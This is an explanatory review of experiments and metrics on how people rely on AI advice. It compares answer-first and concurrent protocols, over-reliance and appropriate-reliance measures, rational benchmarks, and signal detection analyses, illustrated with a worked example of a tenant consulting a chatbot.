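Most experiments force people to choose an answer, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) let them decline. In one of its studies, when no money was at stake, people said "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. A forced choice would have hidden this difference, because people who didn't know would have had to guess. When people were paid for accuracy, the figure with AI advice rose from 1% to 7%, and across several studies they became more likely to override the AI and got more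 answers right. An experiment that pays the same regardless of accuracy may therefore overstate how much people rely on AI when they have something to lose.

People can also delegate a whole task, as the tenant does if she lets an AI agent write and file her claim without reading it. A researcher could count how many of the available tasks people delegate, but only two of the 71 studies that Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed measured delegation. People decide to delegate before they see any output, so the measure reflects their expectations of the AI and their wish to save effort, rather than their opinion of a particular answer.

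In some driving games, the AI drives until the person intervenes, and researchers treat not intervening as reliance. But someone who has stopped paying attention gets the same score as someone who watched closely and approved of every turn.

Ten of the 71 studies asked people how much they had relied on the AI, for example with the item "I relied on the AI suggestion in the previous task". These are self-reports, and people may not know what influenced them. The switch fraction avoids this problem because it compares two recorded answers.

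### Does answering first reduce over-reliance?

Some researchers see the sequential protocol as a safeguard as well as a way to measure reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggested in 2021 that making people commit to an answer first would force them to think, and so help them notice when the AI is wrong. In their experiment, people who answered first accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice at once with an explanation. Green and Chen had found in 2019 that people also performed better when they answered first. But in both comparisons, the people who saw the advice at once also got an explanation, so the explanations might have caused the difference.

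In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people recruited online, of whom 298 finished, to imagine working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 students from a real dataset, participants looked at grades, exams, family background and tuition debts, saw an AI's prediction, and decided whether the student would graduate or drop out. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to answer before seeing the prediction (146 people) or saw it immediately (152 people). Separately, they randomly varied whether an explanation highlighted three features that supported the prediction.

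Spillner and colleagues used a simulated AI whose 15 predictions they fixed in advance. They made 4 of them wrong, for an accuracy of 73%. Real models can easily get more than 95% right on this task, so accepting every prediction from one would have been sensible. People in a preliminary test got about 70% right, so the simulated AI was likely to be only slightly better than the participants. Participants did not find out how they had done until the end.

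On average, people agreed with the AI in 73.3% of cases. Those who answered before seeing its advice switched to its answer in 34.7% of the cases where they had disagreed. If their overall agreement rate was about the same as the whole sample's, the formula above implies that roughly 59% of their first answers already matched the AI's, so most of their agreement would have existed before they saw any advice.

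Answering first increased over-reliance, with or without explanations. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the sequential group as in the concurrent group. If the concurrent group had accepted half of the wrong predictions, the sequential group would have accepted about 61%. Overall agreement was also slightly higher in the sequential group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

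Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's predictions, and so more easily swayed by wrong ones. Their measure of over-reliance doesn't fully support this, because it counts every final answer that matched a wrong prediction, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the prediction. Some of the increase in measured over-reliance could therefore come from people who chose a wrong answer and kept it after the AI gave the same one.

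The result also depends on four wrong predictions, which were the same for every participant, so a different set of students might have produced a different result. Participants had no real stake in getting the answers right. Still, the experiment is good evidence that answering first doesn't always make people more careful.

The effects on trust were different. At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about the AI, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

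| | Advice visible at once | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |

The protocol had no clear effect on trust overall, but explanations were associated with higher trust when people answered first and slightly lower trust when they didn't. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that splits a complex task into steps, and also found no clear overall effect on trust. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI than those who didn't, but both groups relied on it about equally.

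Trust scores correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, while the two fractions correlated at 0.70 with each other. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct. The questionnaire alone would not have shown that the sequential protocol increased over-reliance.

### How answering first could change reliance

Answering first could also make people rely on the AI less. Once the tenant has written down that her landlord must return the deposit, she may want to defend that answer, particularly if she was sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after the analysis controlled for whether the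 person or the AI was right. The odds ratio was 0.58, which would reduce an even chance of adopting the AI's answer to about 37%. But the study can't show that writing down an answer makes people hold on to it, because everyone answered first and the study did not vary their confidence.

A study of veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues, summarised by Spillner and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. The radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI if they had to give their own reading first. Because they were experts in their field, they may have been more confident in their first answers than online participants were in their guesses about students.

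Giving a first answer also lets people compare the AI's answer with their own. In most of these experiments, participants never learn whether the AI was right, so they may judge it by how often it agrees with them. The tenant might trust a chatbot more after it has confirmed three of her answers, and then accept its fourth even though it contradicts hers. With a concurrent protocol, she might not notice this agreement because she would never have worked out her own answers. Asking for a second answer could also influence participants, since it may suggest that the researcher expects them to reconsider.

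The AI can also influence first answers. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) argue in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* that people learn from advice, so advice on earlier questions can improve their first estimates on later ones. Someone who learns from the AI in this way will disagree with it less often and have fewer chances to switch. Her switch fraction would leave out the AI's influence on her first answers.

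The order of information matters even when people don't have to answer first. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. They agreed with the summary more when it came first, and it often did not change their opinion when it came after the reviews. Search engines now often put an AI summary above the other results, so an experiment that shows the AI's advice last may underestimate its influence in search.

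Researchers can partly avoid these problems by adding a group that never sees the AI's advice. If that group's answers match the AI's in 60% of cases, and the answers of people who see the advice from the start match in 84%, the advice raised agreement by 24 percentage points. Nobody has to answer twice, but the comparison gives only a group average. It doesn't show which people changed their minds, or whether they had been right before.

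## Separating over-reliance from appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI appropriately when they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act accordingly. To measure this, a researcher has to know which advice was right, and it helps to know what each person would have answered alone. In a sequential experiment, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, so every decision falls into one of eight combinations. Researchers disagree about which of the eight count as over-reliance.

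### Eight combinations and three views

Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the literature and call them traditional, appropriateness and dominance. The table shows how each view classifies the eight combinations and how often each combination occurs in the earlier example of 100 decisions.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
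|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
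| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

In the traditional view, researchers compare only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. This also works in concurrent experiments, where people see the advice from the start and give no first answer. But, like the measure Spillner and colleagues used, it counts people as over-reliant even if they had already made the same mistake as the AI.

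*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the appropriateness view, which counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that persuades someone to give up a right answer and an AI that repeats a mistake she would have made anyway.

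Studies that leave out cases where the AI agrees with the user can miss harm caused by that agreement. A tenant who wrongly believes that her landlord may charge her for ordinary wear might have looked up the law if the chatbot had not confirmed her mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. To detect this harm, researchers would need a comparison group that answers twice without advice, to see how often people correct themselves.

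Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, proposed the dominance view, a way to assess how much an AI changes people's decisions and whether it changes them for better or worse. They call the harmful influence automation bias and the helpful influence algorithm appreciation. In the last column of the table, "over-reliance" means replacing one's own answer with the AI's, so it can be beneficial. Most other researchers would call the beneficial kind appropriate reliance.

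All three views are simplest when there are only two possible answers. With more, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The tenant might think her landlord can deduct £40, and the chatbot might answer £60, when he can deduct nothing. She has no right answer to keep or adopt, so the appropriateness view leaves this case out too.

### The formulas applied to 100 decisions

In the example, the AI gave right advice 80 times and wrong advice 20 times. The traditional view gives two rates:

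over-reliance = final answers that match wrong advice / all wrong advice = 16/20 = 80%

under-reliance = final answers that reject right advice / all right advice = 12/80 = 15%

Only 6 of the 16 accepted mistakes replaced a right answer. In the other 10 cases, the person had already made the same mistake. The appropriateness view leaves those 10 out:

RAIR = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right = 18/30 = 0.60

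RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong = 4/10 = 0.40

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports these two measures along with a third, accuracy with initial disagreement:

accuracy with initial disagreement = right final answers after a disagreement / all disagreements = 22/40 = 55%

Some researchers calculate over-reliance in other ways. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis count only right answers that became wrong and divide by all initial disagreements, which gives 6/40, or 15%. Their formula for under-reliance gives 12/40, or 30%. By these rates, this person's main problem is under-reliance, whereas by the traditional rates it is over-reliance. A third method, subtracting RSR from 1, gives an over-reliance of 60%. Eckhardt and colleagues trace the difference to two research traditions. Automation researchers count the mistakes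 people accept, while advice researchers count the times people change their minds.

### More right answers without better judgment

The person in the example got 60 answers right alone and 72 with the AI's advice, but this improvement doesn't show that she used the advice well. She switched to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements both when the AI was right (18 of 30) and when it was wrong (6 of 10), so she would have done as well on average by switching at random at that rate. Her score rose only because the AI was right in three quarters of the disagreements. If she had accepted all of the AI's answers, she would have got 80 right.

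One can see this by adding RAIR and RSR. Someone who switches at random with probability p has an average RAIR of p and an average RSR of 1 − p, so the sum averages 1. If the sum is above 1, the person switched more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The table compares her with the two other people who switched 24 times and with two who follow a fixed rule.

| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy with initial disagreement | Final accuracy |
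|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 80% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 55% | 72% |
| More discerning person | 50% | 7.5% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 85% | 84% |
| Less discerning person | 100% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.00 | 35% | 64% |
| Always accepts the advice | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 80% |
| Never changes an answer | 50% | 37.5% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 25% | 60% |

The person who always accepts the advice has nearly the same final accuracy as the more discerning person, without judging whether any of the advice is right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality. Accuracy with initial disagreement has the same weakness, since it also rises when people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right.

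The over-reliance rate can mislead in the opposite direction. It is 50% both for the more discerning person and for someone who ignores the AI. Suppose a company adds a warning, "This AI makes mistakes", and the person in the example stops changing her answers. Her over-reliance falls from 80% to 50% and her RSR rises from 0.40 to 1, but her under-reliance rises from 15% to 37.5% and she loses all 12 right answers she gained from the AI. A study that reported only over-reliance and RSR would make the warning look successful.

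Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for appropriate reliance, which is that people with AI advice should do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. The AI gets 80 right in the example. The person adds the 4 right answers that she keeps against wrong advice and loses the 12 pieces of right advice that she rejects, which leaves 72. To beat the AI, she has to add more than she loses:

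RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

IA is the number of cases where the person's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and CA is the number where the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.40 × 30 = 12, so she does not meet the condition. Schemmer and colleagues give only this condition, which is enough if the AI is at least as accurate as the person. If the person is more accurate than the AI, she can beat the AI and still do worse than she would have alone. To avoid that, RAIR × CA also has to exceed (1 − RSR) × IA.

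People working with AI often fall short of this standard. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person alone or the AI alone.

Accepting all of an AI's advice can be sensible. If the AI's mistakes follow no pattern that people could notice, nobody can pick out the bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues say that people should then always accept advice from an AI that is more accurate than they are, at least if accuracy is the only goal. They cite earlier researchers who thought it appropriate for a person who is right 50% of the time to always rely on a system that is right 99% of the time. An RSR of 0 could therefore come from laziness or from good sense. To tell which, a researcher would have to work out how well participants could have done with the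 information they had.

### Measures of dominance

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, turn the dominance view into a long list of measures. Dominance strength is the share of all decisions that people change, or 0.24 in the example. Dominance orientation shows whether the changes were for the better:

dominance orientation = (changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong answer) / all changes = (18 − 6)/24 = 0.50

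The more discerning person scores 1, the less discerning one 0.17 and the person in the example 0.50, so the measure separates three people with identical switch fractions. But 0.50 looks like a good score, even though the person in the example switches no better than at random. A positive orientation is easy to get when the AI is right in most disagreements.

Campagner and colleagues measure automation bias by dividing the odds that a person gives up a right answer after wrong advice by the odds that she keeps it. Both odds are calculated over all decisions, so in the example the ratio is (6/94)/(4/96), or about 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the person gave up right answers after wrong advice more often than she kept them. A similar ratio for self-anchoring bias compares how often people keep a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they correct it.

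Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but this did not necessarily mean that the clinicians were using it well. In the study of MRI scans, the ratio for self-anchoring was 6.94, meaning that when the AI was right and the clinicians were wrong, they left up to about seven mistakes uncorrected for every one they corrected.

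Campagner and colleagues object to RAIR and RSR because each uses only some of the decisions, which makes the estimates less precise. The example has this problem, since its RSR comes from 10 decisions and a single different choice would change it by 0.10. But their own ratio for automation bias has the same problem, because the person still had only 10 chances to resist wrong advice, even though the ratio divides by 100.

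### Experiments that try to improve reliance

Some early attempts to improve reliance focused on over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the three cognitive forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the other designs with AI, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately.

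When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who agreed with it from 64% to 48%. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% among people who had no AI. Across all meals, however, people found the right ingredient about equally often with cognitive forcing (57%) and without it (56%), so they probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67% in those cases, which could be chance. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

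Schemmer and colleagues used RAIR and RSR to test the effect of explanations. In a sequential experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For half of the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that influenced its verdict. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
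|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised RAIR, with borderline statistical support (p = 0.05), and had no clear effect on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not accept more advice indiscriminately, because that would have lowered RSR. They also take the high RSR in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

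The second conclusion does not follow. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the disagreements where it was right and 28.1% of those where it was wrong. They kept most of their right answers because they kept most of their answers, whether right or wrong. With explanations, the figures were 38.9% and 30.5%, so people may have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, but the margins of error are wide enough that the improvement could be due to chance. People's answers after advice were also not clearly better than their first answers, so by the researchers' own standard neither group relied on the AI appropriately.

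Participants in the experiment who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they adopted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Both links were weak. Participants rated their trust only after all the reviews, so their ratings may partly reflect how often they had followed the AI.

Other kinds of explanation can make people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features had influenced the AI. But RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. Both estimates were very imprecise, as the increase in RAIR could be anywhere from almost nothing to 33%, and the fall in RSR from 1% to 25%.

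Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more recent experiment, in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars. An AI advised them by combining an assessment based on photos with one based on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not a sign of better advice.

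When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When they could see that the assessments disagreed, their decisions did not change. Showing the separate assessments still seemed to improve appropriate reliance overall, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance. With an AI that is right three times out of four, accepting more advice produces more successes than failures, so a score that counts right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected can rise even though people also accept more wrong advice.

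### What 22 studies measured

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The table shows how many studies used each measure.

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
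| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 5 |

Participants in 20 of the studies were novices, mostly crowd workers who do short tasks online for pay. Their inexperience matters more for appropriate reliance than for reliance in general, because people need some knowledge of a subject to spot wrong advice. In the hotel review experiment, people were right only slightly more often than they would have been by guessing. A low RAIR or RSR on such a task is weak evidence of how well a housing lawyer would judge a chatbot's account of tenancy law.

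Seven studies simulated the AI instead of using a real model. Simulation lets researchers control how often the AI is wrong, but they also have to invent its mistakes. Whenever the AI in Buçinca and colleagues' study was wrong, it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A real model's mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than invented ones.

Among studies of how to improve reliance, seven found that what they tested helped, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, second opinions, explanations in the form of logical rules, and greater mental effort among what helped. Neither explanations based on examples or features nor showing how uncertain the AI was had an effect. Difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI made reliance worse.

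The list of what helped deserves some caution. According to the review's tables, the studies cited for cognitive forcing and mental effort measured over-reliance but not under-reliance or RAIR, so they could not show directly whether people also rejected correct advice more often. The benefit of second opinions is also doubtful. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a second opinion that contradicted the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right.

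### Questions with no agreed right answer

Over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR, RSR and accuracy with initial disagreement can be calculated only if someone can decide which answers are right. A researcher can do this when the tenant asks whether her landlord may charge for ordinary wear, but not when she asks whether she ought to sue a landlord who was kind to her when she lost her job. In the second case, the researcher can still calculate the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, but these show only that the chatbot influenced her, not whether that influence was appropriate.

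This limits what researchers can conclude about chatbots. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied tasks where people accept or reject one of a few fixed answers, while generative AI output often has no single right version. Many replies are also partly right. A chatbot might give the tenant the correct deadline for a claim, the wrong court fee, and a debatable opinion about whether the claim is worth the trouble. Researchers could score the deadline and the fee separately and leave out the opinion, but she may act on the opinion.

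Another option is to treat a panel's majority view as the right answer. This works if the panel mostly agrees. It would not have worked in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, which used Facebook posts that had split opinion. A participant labelled over-reliant there would only have sided with the AI against a narrow majority.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* instead examines how people choose between AI advisors whose decisions and values match their own to different degrees. Matching the user's values is a plausible standard for personal advice, since the tenant has to live with her choice. But she might prefer a chatbot that shares her values because it never challenges her, and the match alone would not show whether its advice had improved her decision.

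Researchers can test whether people distinguish good advice from bad without deciding which advice is correct, by varying the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites work showing that AI advice can sway moral judgments even when the AI is inconsistent. A chatbot could advise half of the tenants to sue and the other half not to. If both groups moved equally far towards its advice, they would be responding to the recommendation more than to the facts of the case.

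Varying the quality of the reasons would be more informative. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers have already studied AI systems that give a right answer with a wrong explanation. A study could give two groups of tenants the same recommendation to sue, with an accurate account of the costs for one group and an account that contradicts the court's published fees for the other. If both groups followed the recommendation equally often, they would not be telling good advice from bad, whatever the right decision was.

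## Scoring reliance against the best achievable decision

Measures such as the over-reliance rate and RSR depend on whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, which people don't know when they decide. Suppose a chatbot has been right about every court deadline the tenant has looked up, but gives her the wrong deadline for her deposit claim. If she accepts the answer, a researcher using these measures would call her over-reliant, although she had good reason to accept it.

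Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance outcome-graded when it is judged by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct. In one of their examples, an AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical files will repay, and one of them defaults. A loan officer who accepted both predictions would have relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, even though she could not have known which applicant would default. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts accepting advice as appropriate when people can expect the AI to do better than they would.

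What people can expect depends on what they know. They may know only the AI's past record, or they may recognise a type of case it tends to get wrong. To score someone's strategy, a researcher must decide which information to take into account.

### The rational benchmark

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. The researcher first sets the payoff, for example 50 cents for each right answer, and then lists the signals, meaning everything a person sees before the final decision: the details of the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice. The rational decision-maker sees these signals and knows how often each answer is right when they appear. She chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff, but she doesn't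 know the outcome, so she is sometimes wrong.

In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the person and the AI agreed in 60 cases and were right in 50 of them. Suppose the other 40 can be told apart only by a mark showing whether the AI's confidence is high or low.

| AI's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28 | 25 | 3 | Follow the AI |
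| Low | 12 | 5 | 7 | Keep own answer |

A rational user gets 25 + 7 = 32 of the disagreements right, and 82 decisions right in total. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. They compare it with a rational baseline, which is the better of always following the AI (80) and never following it (60). The difference of 2 is the most anyone can expect to gain by using both answers instead of only the better one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that an AI's accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is as an adviser, because its usefulness depends on what the person already knows.

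The rational user scores much worse when judged in hindsight, even though nobody with the same information could expect to get more answers right. She gives up three right answers for wrong advice, so her RSR is 0.70. She also shares ten of the AI's mistakes, which brings her over-reliance rate to 13/20, or 65%.

### Two sources of loss

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the switch fraction. The appropriate level is the rational user's, which here is 28/40, or 70%. The person in the example followed the AI in 24 of the 40 disagreements, or 60%, so by this definition she relied on it too little. Judged by her traditional over-reliance rate of 80%, she had seemed to rely on it too much.

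She also followed it in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but in the best-chosen cases. They call this the mis-reliant rational benchmark. With 24 cases to choose, the best plan is to take them all from the 28 with high confidence:

- Following the AI in 24 of these cases gives 24 × 25/28 ≈ 21.4 right answers.
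- Keeping her own answer in the other four gives 4 × 3/28 ≈ 0.4.
- Keeping her own answer in all 12 low-confidence cases gives 7.
- The cases where she and the AI agreed give 50.

The total is about 78.9. The ten right answers that separate her 72 from the rational user's 82 therefore divide into two losses:

reliance loss = 82 − 78.9 = 3.1

discrimination loss = 78.9 − 72 = 6.9

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which makes experiments with different payoffs comparable. The gap here is only 2, so the losses become about 1.6 and 3.4. The combined loss is five times what a rational user could gain from having both answers.

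| | Followed the AI | Best expected score at that rate | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 60% | 78.9 | 72 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Less discerning person | 60% | 78.9 | 64 | 3.1 | 14.9 |
| Always accepts the advice | 100% | 80 | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| Never changes an answer | 0% | 60 | 60 | 22 | 0 |

The larger loss doesn't necessarily show which remedy is best. The person in the example loses more from failing to tell cases apart, yet she could recover eight of her ten lost answers by accepting everything the AI says. Someone who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss because she never chooses between cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attempt to reduce one loss will probably change the other.

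### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Lai and Tan had found that people did better with more help from the AI. The reanalysis showed that people would have done better still by always following the AI, whichever version of its advice they saw. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, so even a rational user would have gained little from also using people's own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

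The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used questions from the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations didn't improve their performance further, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more, so a general warning about the AI's mistakes would probably have achieved little.

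In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction and others saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. According to Guo and colleagues, answering first reduced the reliance loss and slightly increased the discrimination loss. Spillner and colleagues found more over-reliance when people answered first, but they measured it by counting the AI mistakes people accepted, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Guo and colleagues.

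The benchmarks in these reanalyses are probably too high. When the signal is a whole hotel review, almost every case is unique, and the main calculation treats the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities. The imaginary user then in effect knows who was right about each review, so the benchmark again depends on hindsight. In the example, this method would raise the benchmark from 82 to 90, the number of decisions in which at least one of the two answers was right. Guo and colleagues also tried a more cautious method that groups similar cases, and they report that it supports the same conclusions, though the exact size of the losses is less certain.

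### Signal detection

Signal detection theory is an older way to separate how well people tell cases apart from how readily they say yes. Applied to disagreements with an AI, the hit rate (for right advice that a person follows) is the same as RAIR, and the false-alarm rate (for wrong advice that she follows) is 1 − RSR. Her sensitivity, d′, and her response bias, c, are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

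c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A negative c means she tends to accept advice, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

The person in the example has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.60, so d′ = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and c = −0.25. The rational user has a hit rate of 25/30 and a false-alarm rate of 3/10, so d′ = 1.49 and c = −0.22.

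The two users have almost the same bias, so signal detection attributes nearly the whole gap of ten answers to sensitivity. Guo and colleagues' method attributes 3.1 of those answers to relying too little. The methods differ because someone who gets better at recognising right advice will also follow the AI more often, provided most of its advice is right. Signal detection counts that increase as part of the person's better judgment, while Guo and colleagues count it as a change in reliance. A study's finding that people "rely too little" may therefore depend on which method it uses.

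*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as identifying skin cancer and fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were strongly inclined to keep their own answers. Explanations did not consistently improve either measure.

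Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by having a person and an AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. In simulations with the same data, this method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

Signal detection can also show when an improvement in accuracy is only a change in bias. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing the separate assessments raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%. The share of wrong advice they followed rose too, from 58.1% to 64.2%. The corresponding d′ was 0.31 before and 0.30 after, while c fell from −0.36 to −0.51. People had become readier to accept advice and no better at judging it. (These rates include cases where people would have agreed with the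 AI anyway, so they aren't comparable with those from Berger and colleagues.)

d′ is unstable when it is calculated from few cases. The more discerning person in the earlier example never followed wrong advice, so her rate is 0, and because z(0) is minus infinity, her d′ is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of trials. She received ten pieces of wrong advice, so her corrected rate is 0.05 and her d′ is about 2.5, but this value depends heavily on the correction.

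### Payoffs and signals

The calculations so far count every right answer equally. Researchers can arrange this by paying a fixed sum for each one, but outside an experiment the stakes vary. Suppose the 40 disagreements are all about whether to sue, with the AI in favour and the person against. Suing gains £50 if the AI is right and loses £500 if it is wrong. Following the 28 high-confidence recommendations would gain 25 × £50 = £1,250 and lose 3 × £500 = £1,500. The rational user would now reject all of the advice, and the appropriate reliance level would fall from 70% to zero. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best response bias in signal detection also depends on the payoffs.

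The list of signals matters as much, and if people regularly beat the benchmark, the list is missing one. The more discerning person got 84 decisions right, two more than the rational user. She may have been lucky, but if she had picked her 24 cases at random from those with high confidence, she would have avoided all three mistakes only about once in 800 attempts. More likely, she used a signal that the researcher left out, such as that some of the advice cited a repealed law.

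A benchmark can also include signals that people never noticed. Mishra and colleagues did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments, so they can't distinguish people who ignored a disagreement from people who didn't see it. Participants also usually don't know the probabilities. The rational user knows that high-confidence advice is right in 25 of 28 disagreements. A participant who gets no feedback can't learn this, so part of her discrimination loss may come from not being told it.

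A researcher cannot list every signal for a chatbot, because the signals would include its tone, its sources, the earlier conversation and everything the tenant knows about her flat. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) partly helps with a method for estimating how much useful information each signal adds and whether people's decisions contain information that the AI's decisions lack. A researcher could use it to detect that something is missing without knowing what it is.

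### The cost of checking

Guo and colleagues' rational user takes in every signal for free. The tenant might need an evening to read the law on deposits, and sometimes the answer isn't worth an evening. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add this cost to the decision. In their model, a person can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own, and she does best to accept if:

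AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

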